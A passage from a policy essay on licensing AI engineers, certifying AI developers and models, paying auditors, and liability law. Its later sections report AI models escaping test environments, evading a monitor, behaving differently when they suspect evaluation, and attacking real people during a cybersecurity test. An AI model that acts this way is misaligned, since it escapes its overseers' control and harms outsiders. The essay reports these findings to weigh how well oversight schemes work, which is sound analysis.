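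The plan leaves out some of the work that worries people most. Sharma would exempt people who do research in laboratories or contribute to open-source projects, on the grounds that they are not building systems for the public. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. And a developer that published a model's weights might claim the open-source exemption. Sharma probably doesn't intend this, because the article also suggests that the profession could forbid members to publish highly capable models. The board would also have to decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. If it doesn't, a developer's safety team might have no licences to lose and no professional rules to cite.

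The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants the licensing standards of professional engineers to apply to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with "a direct impact on public safety". It also wants upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the first launch, which makes sense for models that developers change every few weeks. But it is hard to say whether a general-purpose chatbot has such an impact. It does if a hospital relies on it or an attacker uses it against a power grid, and the developer may not know about either. NSPE also represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in more work requiring a licence.

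### Judging engineers as courts judge doctors

A licence could also change what a jury may decide. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) examines whether courts should hold people who train AI models to the customary-care standard used for doctors. Under that standard, jurors cannot second-guess the profession's customs, and they usually need expert witnesses to tell them what those customs are. Even a practice that only a minority of the profession follows can be acceptable. In many states, the plaintiff must also produce a certificate from a member of the profession saying that the claim has merit. But the rule helps victims in one way, because professionals cannot use a contract to escape malpractice claims.

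Choi thinks courts should defer to an occupation in this way only if its practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are common even when the work is competent, and society needs the service despite those outcomes. Surgery meets all three conditions, since patients die even under good surgeons but people still need surgery.

AI clearly meets the condition about bad outcomes. Choi finds that whether it meets the condition about judgement is a closer question than for ordinary software. Developers choose a model's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, but much of the other work is routine or follows established mathematics. Test results are also more informative for AI. A conventional program can fail at any point in its code, so success on a thousand inputs is little evidence that it will handle the next one. An AI model is a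 smooth mathematical function, so its performance on examples outside its training data is some evidence of how it will perform on similar ones.

The remaining condition was the hardest to meet when Choi wrote in early 2024, because AI services were profitable but society did not obviously need them. Choi compared them to air travel in the 1930s, when the Restatement classed flying as ultrahazardous and airlines paid for crashes whether or not they had been careless. Choi concluded that strict liability suited AI best for the time being, and that courts could move to customary care or ordinary negligence as the technology became part of everyday life. Choi's other article, described in the first section, is more favourable to customary care. AI has spread a great deal since Choi wrote, so a court might now find that society needs it.

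Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether licensing affects the standard of care that courts apply. Sharma argues that courts will not apply customary care to AI engineers until the law licenses them, and cites cases in which courts refused to treat computer specialists as professionals because they were unlicensed. Choi replies that licences and codes of ethics are neither necessary nor sufficient, because courts began deferring to doctors when medicine was poorly regarded and badly organised. A legislature could settle the question by writing the standard of care into the licensing law.

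Judging AI engineers by their profession's customary practice might not lead to more testing. Jurors could no longer find the whole profession careless, which *The T.J. Hooper* now allows, so an engineer could avoid liability for skipping a test that everybody else skipped. According to a Jotwell review of Choi's article, AI modelers may face far greater liability under the ordinary negligence standard.

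Sharma presents this leniency as a benefit to careful engineers, whom jurors might otherwise blame for any bad outcome. I agree, because an earlier section showed that developers may skip worthwhile tests if they expect courts to find them at fault anyway. But customary care gives engineers no legal reason to do more than their colleagues, so its value depends on how good the profession's standards are. A licensing law should also say whether the leniency extends to the company. If it did, licensing the engineers could make it harder to sue their employer for a reckless launch.

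Malpractice law might help victims who have lost only money. Sharma writes that courts eventually let outsiders recover such losses from professionals, and quotes a 1968 decision in which a judge expected this to make accountants more careful. But some courts still follow the stricter rule of *Ultramares*, the case of the careless accountants, and most others let outsiders sue only if they belong to a limited group that the professional knew would rely on the work. A victim of fraud by an AI agent therefore could not count on winning just because its developers were licensed.

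### Who signs, and what a refusal costs

Large teams build AI models, so it may be unclear whom a tribunal would punish. Sharma draws an answer from the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part, but the professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers found that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would similarly hold whoever gives final approval to an AI model responsible for everything from the choice of data to the red-teaming.

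In the first section's example, six more weeks of testing before a release were worth twice what they cost. Suppose the law now requires a licensed engineer to sign for the release, and that engineer is the head of testing, who believes the six weeks are necessary. If she refuses to sign, she has a 30% chance of losing her job, and with it $2 million in pay and shares, so refusing costs her $600,000 on average. If she signs, there is a 2% chance of a disaster, and a 50% chance that the licensing board would then revoke her licence, costing her $10 million in future earnings. Signing costs her only $100,000 on average, so she signs.

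Malpractice damages would hardly change this, because Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. Sharma hopes this insurance will ensure victims can recover their losses. It might for ordinary injuries, but one engineer's policy would cover very little of a $2 billion disaster.

The licence would have more effect if the board inspected releases without waiting for a disaster. If it inspected one release in ten and revoked the licence of anyone who had approved a model without the required tests, signing would cost the head of testing about $1.1 million on average, and she would refuse. Protecting her job could also work, but only if the chance of dismissal fell below 5%. Sharma's tribunal would rely largely on complaints, and the article concedes that American medical boards are too short of money and staff to monitor doctors properly. An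 AI board that inspected releases regularly would need a much larger budget.

The employer could also ask somebody else to sign. If ten of its engineers were senior enough to sign, and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the company would find one who agreed about nine times out of ten. The law could make this harder by requiring the company to record each refusal and show it to the next person asked. American public companies already have to disclose certain disagreements with an auditor who leaves.

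*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) responds to the objection that licensing engineers would regulate the wrong people, because executives decide when to launch. It gives the example of a hospital, whose board sets the budget but cannot impose cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice. Similarly, a licensed engineer could tell managers that their timetable would require her to break her profession's rules.

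This works only if the rules are specific. A surgeon can point to a guideline that forbids operating without certain checks. If the AI standard requires only adequate testing, the company can find another expert who thinks the existing testing is enough. Under customary care, that expert's opinion may be all the second signer needs.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to protect dissent. On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* reported that the company had dismissed three people after an internal investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

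In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published details. Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also say they fear that the handling of their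 dismissals has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A licensing system might have helped in two ways. First, it could have imposed the professional duty Sharma wants, to share information about serious risks. The American Medical Association similarly condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain. If such a duty had clearly covered conversations with an outside investigator, OpenAI would have found it harder to treat them as misconduct. Second, a professional tribunal could have examined what the researchers shared and then published its findings.

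But professional codes also protect confidential information, and OpenAI says the case was about that. A tribunal might have agreed with the company. Even if it had cleared the researchers, they could have kept their licences but not their jobs, because Sharma's board would discipline engineers, not their employers.

The law would have to restrict dismissal to protect practitioners' jobs. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, though courts make exceptions. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor at a drug company objected to testing a children's medicine high in saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she left and sued, relying partly on the Hippocratic oath. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but she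 lost because the oath did not clearly forbid the research and the court saw the dispute as a difference of medical opinion.

An oath to do no harm would probably give little protection to an AI researcher fired for refusing to approve a model, because disagreements about whether a model is ready are usually differences of expert opinion. A statute would protect the researcher much better if it banned dismissal for refusing to approve a model that had not passed a specified test, or for answering an investigator's questions.

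### What would the examination test?

People can already get credentials in this field. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate for "AI governance professionals". Its exam covers the laws and standards that apply to AI, and how an organisation should manage the development and use of AI systems. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers credentials in auditing AI and managing its security, aimed at people who already hold a qualification in auditing or security. This knowledge is useful to a bank that buys an AI system, but it is quite different from the skill of testing whether a new frontier model will deceive its users or escape from a test environment.

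No examination can test that skill well until experts agree on how to practise it. Sharma accepts that existing AI standards are "threadbare" compared with those in medicine, but argues that professions don't need complete knowledge, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. In Sharma's view, standards can begin by banning the worst practices and become more detailed as the field learns. Sharma adds that some people build models without understanding basic statistics, and that red-teaming is already an established way to look for faults.

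This reply is convincing for the Covid-19 tools, because an examiner could have taught their makers not to test a system on flawed data, which would have prevented many of the errors. It is less convincing for frontier models. Choi is fairly hopeful about measuring AI performance, but the best-established methods suit tasks with a known right answer, such as spotting a tumour. Choi acknowledges that systems that generate new material are much harder to check, that models often do worse in the real world than in tests, and that attackers can make them behave strangely.

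Standards would also have to keep up with AI. Sharma admires the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts reviewed the literature, proposed criteria and tested them. That took six years, two more than ChatGPT has existed. A board could issue short rules much faster, and Sharma thinks engineers would update them sooner than legislators could. But fast rules would get less of the testing and public scrutiny that gave the manual its authority.

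AI systems now write much of the code at frontier developers, which is another reason to doubt that licensing people would make releases safer. The Hyatt principle partly addresses this doubt by making the person who seals a design responsible for all of it, whoever drew the plans. An engineer could likewise be responsible for code that no human wrote, which would give her a reason to insist on checks she trusts. But a structural engineer can recalculate the load on a beam, whereas nobody can read everything that a large team of AI agents produces in a week. The signer would have to rely on other AI systems to review the code, and unless the licensing standard specified when that review is good enough, her signature would mainly determine whom to blame.

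### The exam that few software engineers took

The United States has already tried to license software engineers. Texas became the first state to do so in 1998, and at first accepted experience in place of an exam. From 2006, candidates had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the Texas licensing board and two bodies linked to IEEE, a professional association for electrical and computer engineers, then developed a software engineering exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying first offered it in 2013.

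Only 81 people had taken the software engineering PE exam after five annual sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that it had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019. Tim Miller, its director of exam services, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam if state boards don't regulate the profession.

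The episode provides little evidence on whether a compulsory licence would make software safer, since most programmers could ignore this one. It does suggest that a voluntary licence for AI safety staff would attract few people unless employers, insurers or the law demanded it. A frontier developer would probably hire a brilliant researcher without a certificate over an average researcher with one.

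### Does licensing improve the work?

Licensing also restricts who may enter a profession, which can raise prices and protect existing members from competition. Sharma agrees that some American licences are hard to defend, such as those for hair braiders, and notes that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But Sharma argues that critics rely too much on such stories. Even some of the harshest critics accept that a licence may be worthwhile when customers cannot judge the quality of the work, as with AI testing.

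The evidence from other occupations is mixed. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied midwifery laws that American states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940. Because the laws began at different times, they could compare changes in death rates where midwives came to need a licence with changes elsewhere. They found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8% and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. They called this the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health.

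Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, found that stricter state licensing rules for home improvement workers went with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. They used records from a large website where Americans hire people such as plumbers and painters, covering more than a million requests for work in 2015, according to Stanford News' *The value of occupational licensing dims in the online world*. Customers paid more attention to a worker's reviews than to whether the website had verified a licence.

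One study measured customer satisfaction, which is a poor measure of safety because a customer can tell whether a painter was punctual and neat but may not notice dangerous wiring for years. The midwifery study counted deaths, which makes it more relevant to AI. Conditions in midwifery also favoured licensing. Many midwives had little formal training, and doctors knew by 1900 that cleanliness prevented deadly infections, so examiners had something valuable to test. Licensing might bring similar gains among small companies that adapt AI models without knowing how to test them. It would probably do less at a frontier developer whose staff already know the standard tests, unless it also gave those staff the power to delay a launch.

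Restricting entry could do more harm in AI than in midwifery, because so few people have the relevant skills. Choi cites a 2019 estimate that the world might have as few as 22,000 highly trained AI specialists. The number has surely grown, but those qualified to approve a frontier model must still be a small fraction of it. Sharma argues that licences would help new companies, because engineers who left a large developer could use their licences to reassure investors and customers. That may be true if licences are fairly easy to get, but if they are scarce, the largest developers can outbid everyone else for licence holders. A start-up that cannot hire a licence holder to approve its model cannot release it, however well it has tested it.

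## What does certifying a company or a model achieve?

An engineer's licence binds the engineer but not the managers who set the launch date. Certifying the company or the model would put direct pressure on those managers. The effect depends on what the certifier examines, and most existing schemes cover a company's procedures rather than its models.

### A certificate for good management

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must set objectives, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, and choose controls from a standard list, explaining any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside certifier then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. A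 certificate usually lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

The standard contains no test that a model must pass, and the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could both hold the certificate even if one tested its models for two days and the other for two months. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. By September 2026, it had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The certificate concerned how Anthropic manages such risks, not whether a particular test environment would contain a model, so these cases don't mean the certifier made a mistake.

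An audit of a company's procedures can miss a lot if the company knows when it is coming. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system under EU law. The auditors announced their visits, and staff hid the evidence beforehand. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. Newer EU rules on medical devices require surprise visits.

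### Europe's standards

The EU's AI Act uses standards much as the EU's medical device rules do. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and European standards bodies write the details. If a company follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal), the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless authorities show otherwise.

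The EU postponed the rules mainly because the standards were late. The deadline for most high-risk systems moved by sixteen months to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety laws is now August 2028, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. On 19 October 2026, the European Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, a standard for quality management (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The standard helps a company show that it has the right procedures, but not that a system is accurate or secure, which are separate requirements.

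Companies help write these standards, and outsiders can't easily see how much influence those companies have. On 27 November, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her request matters because a weak standard would give a company the same legal presumption as a strong one. The Act also lets providers of most high-risk systems check their own work without an outside certifier.

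Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, which already applies. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce "systemic" risks, and most have signed a code of practice that explains how. Under one of the code's commitments, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The developer must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the code, but this does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard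 would.

### State laws on disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or one day if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

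Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A bill in the New York State Senate would add verification in New York by someone the developer hires.

The Illinois auditors compare a developer only with its own framework, so the law rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises six weeks of testing before each release and does only five, while another promises "appropriate" testing and does one week. The auditor would have to report a failure at the first developer and might find nothing wrong at the second. The first developer's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next time.

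### Who would judge whether the framework is good enough?

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to deal with this problem in the *Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. Large frontier developers would have had to hire private verifiers licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Twice a year, and whenever CAISI's director asked, the verifiers would have checked that the developer was complying with the law and judged whether its framework was adequate. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale.

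In July, the same sponsors put the audit provisions into a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of spending would also need a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months. The verifier's assessments and the developer's published framework would both have to cover models that the company uses only internally.

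Verifiers would measure a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test compares all of a model's benefits with all of its remaining risk, whereas the Hand formula considers one precaution at a time. In the earlier example of a $200 billion disaster, the developer could reduce expected harm from $4 billion to $200 million by spending $200 million on safety. If the model's benefits were worth $5 billion, the developer would meet the bill's definition without spending any of that money. Regulators could close this gap when they set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the definition doesn't oblige them to.

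A bad report would not automatically stop a release. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. For lesser problems, developers that broke the rules on audits and verification would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

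Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because the verifiers can adapt as methods improve. OpenAI supports the audits too (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, so developers would follow one federal law instead of three state laws. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Like the federal liability bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

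### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, companies should have four layers of control. First, they should monitor what their models can do and how the models behave during training and deployment, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and see that managers fix the problems.

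On paper, this covers more than the Illinois audit does, because the auditor is supposed to judge whether the controls work, not only whether the company kept its promises. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

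Companies had already shown that they could skip voluntary checks. Three weeks earlier, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without sending it to the British government's testing body.

| Scheme | What somebody checks | Who checks | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company runs a management system for AI | A certifier the company hires | Only if customers or insurers insist |
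| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data, accuracy, human oversight and other requirements | Usually the provider itself | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, frontier models | Systemic risks and safeguards | The developer, often with outside evaluators | No, but the legal duties behind it are |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports | State officials | Yes |
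| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether the developer follows its own framework | An auditor the developer hires | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, and for the largest developers whether the framework is adequate | An auditor and a licensed verifier, both hired by the developer | If Congress passes it |
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | An outside auditor, who reports to a board committee | No |

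### When a certificate is worth paying for

The economic case for certification is that buyers cannot see how well a developer tested its model. In the earlier $2 billion example, $20 million of testing prevented $60 million of expected harm. Suppose $45 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer's customers and the rest on strangers. Customers would pay another $30 million for a tested model, but if they can't tell which models were tested, they won't pay extra for any of them. A developer that tests would then lose $20 million. If a trustworthy certificate costs $2 million, the developer can collect the $30 million and come out $8 million ahead, so it would test.

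Now suppose the certifier accepts a questionnaire that costs $1 million to fill in, so the developer earns the same certificate without testing. Customers who realize this will stop paying extra. The rest will pay $30 million for nothing and may use the model for riskier work because they trust it.

A certificate that is easy to get can attract the least trustworthy companies, since they have the most to gain from looking trustworthy. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that did not. The sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

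Even a strict and honest certifier gives developers too little reason to test if the people at risk are not the buyers. Suppose customers would suffer only $10 million of the $60 million in harm. They would pay at most $10 million more for a tested model, so the developer would not spend $20 million on testing. The harms that worry people most about frontier models usually fall on people other than the buyers, as when a cyberattack hits a company that never bought the model. For these harms, certification needs support from the law, insurers or liability. An earlier section discussed laws that would reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits.

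### Who pays the auditor?

Almost every scheme in the table lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives the best evidence of how this arrangement can weaken audits and how to fix the problem.

Gujarat required factories with high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. In an experiment, researchers randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. Under this system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories soon after the audits. In the second year, the auditors also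 earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

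Because the new system changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. A simple example suggests why a combination helps. Suppose an AI auditor expects to earn $15 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and a harsh report would create a 40% chance of losing the client. Honesty then costs the auditor $6 million on average. Suppose also that a lenient report would be discovered only after a disaster, with a probability of 2%, and that the auditor would then lose a licence worth $50 million. Leniency costs $1 million on average, so the auditor does better by being lenient. If a regulator repeated one audit in five and always recognised leniency, that cost would rise to $10 million, and the auditor would be honest. If the regulator instead assigned the auditor, so that a harsh report could not lose it the client, even the $1 million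 expected cost would be enough to keep it honest.

The *FRONTIER Act* adopts some of this. A developer could not make a verifier's payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad one. But the developer would still choose whom to hire, so a verifier could still fear losing next year's contract. The bill also doesn't clearly provide for random repeats of the verifiers' tests.

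The strongest penalty for a verifier would be losing its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to fill reports with every conceivable warning, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

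Gujarat is an optimistic comparison for AI for two reasons. First, anyone with the right instrument can measure smoke, so if a second engineer gets a very different reading a few days later, that is good evidence that the first reading was wrong. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, it may be unclear who is wrong. Second, Gujarat's regulator could close factories, and it reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, which probably explains why those plants responded most. An accurate report about an AI model will have less effect if nobody who reads it can delay the release.

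### What voluntary programmes have achieved

The White House accord resembles an older attempt at self-regulation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in 1989 their trade association made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. In its first decade, members reported on their own progress. No outsider verified the reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

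King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using government records of toxic emissions at more than 3,000 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for the size and type of business. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly after the programme began, probably because a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

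*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later comparison covering the years to 2001, tried harder to account for which kinds of companies join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% relative to similar plants. But the same two economists also found that membership reduced industrial accidents by about two-thirds.

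These results are compatible. An explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its plant, so members had good reason to adopt one another's safety methods. Steady pollution mostly harmed the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, the accord will probably do more to prevent failures that embarrass the company or ruin its systems than harms that outsiders suffer and cannot trace. The hacking incidents of 2026 fall in between, because outsiders suffered the intrusions but the public learned which companies were responsible.

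Programmes with outside certifiers have done somewhat better. ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no limits on outcomes. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after adjustment for earlier emissions and compliance history.

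The evidence on workplace safety is weaker. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Customers and shareholders unsurprisingly gained more than injured workers, because ISO 9001 is mainly about satisfying customers.

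Neither study assigned certificates at random, and companies that seek one may already be planning to improve. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a management certificate can modestly improve whatever the standard covers, if an outsider checks compliance. That would be worthwhile at the many companies that adapt AI models with no procedures at all. Frontier developers already have large safety teams and written frameworks, so they would gain less from a standard that requires procedures. Whether their models are safe to release is a harder question.

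### Can a test show that a model is safe?

A certificate for a model would have to be based on tests, and recent models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs of an alignment test (凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026)). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

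A certificate is a prediction about how a model will behave with real users. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results are weak evidence for that prediction, just as speed checks reveal little about a driver who slows down whenever he sees a police car.

Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test reveals it nine times out of ten if the model behaves as it would in real use. Safe models always pass. A model that passes then has only a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, so buyers learn a lot from the certificate. But suppose a dangerous model detects the test in 96% of runs and behaves well whenever it does. A model that passes once now has a 9.7% chance of being dangerous, barely below the 10% chance for an untested model. If detecting the test changed a dangerous model's behaviour in only a quarter of those runs, the figure would be 3.4%.

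The certifier could catch more dangerous models by repeating the test, but only if a model's failures to recognise the test are random. In the worst case above, a hundred runs would then catch a dangerous model about 97% of the time, because it would fail to recognise the test in a few of them. If a model recognises a particular kind of scenario, running that scenario again will not help.

The example also shows that the 96% figure is less informative than it looks, because a careful model might consider that something may be a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. It used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.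 A certifier would need to know how much the model's behaviour changed, but cheema (2026), a LessWrong writer, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates this, or even whether the behaviour became better or worse.

A model that believes it is in a test may still behave badly. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

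Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation wasn't real. A developer should not be able to dismiss a failed test by saying that the model was only playing along. When a model suspects it is being tested, a failure is still informative, but a pass becomes less so. This is more of a problem for certification, which reports passes, than for audits and liability, which can make use of failures.

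A certifier could instead examine the safeguards around a model, for example by checking that a monitoring system catches the model when it misbehaves, whatever its motives. Results on this kind of test are also getting worse. AISI told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

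Models can also do more than before without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor without its best evidence. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

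A certifier today could honestly state that a developer ran certain tests, that outsiders had enough time and access to repeat them, and that specific safeguards stopped specific attacks. It could also confirm that the developer can detect an incident and withdraw the model quickly. It could not honestly certify that a frontier model is safe in general, because no one can yet measure that. The narrower statements would help a customer or a jury judge whether the developer had been careful. They would need to expire when the developer changes the model or evaluators find a better way to test it, which may happen within months at the current pace of development.

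## Has liability made other industries safer?

In Shavell's model, the threat of damages makes people take more care. To test this in practice, economists study industries in which a legislature or court changed who could sue or how much they could win. They usually compare the change in accidents where the law changed with the change elsewhere over the same period. If accidents rose by 15% in states that restricted lawsuits and by 5% in other states, the restriction may have caused the extra ten percentage points, provided nothing else changed in those states at the same time.

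### Soldiers who cannot sue their doctors

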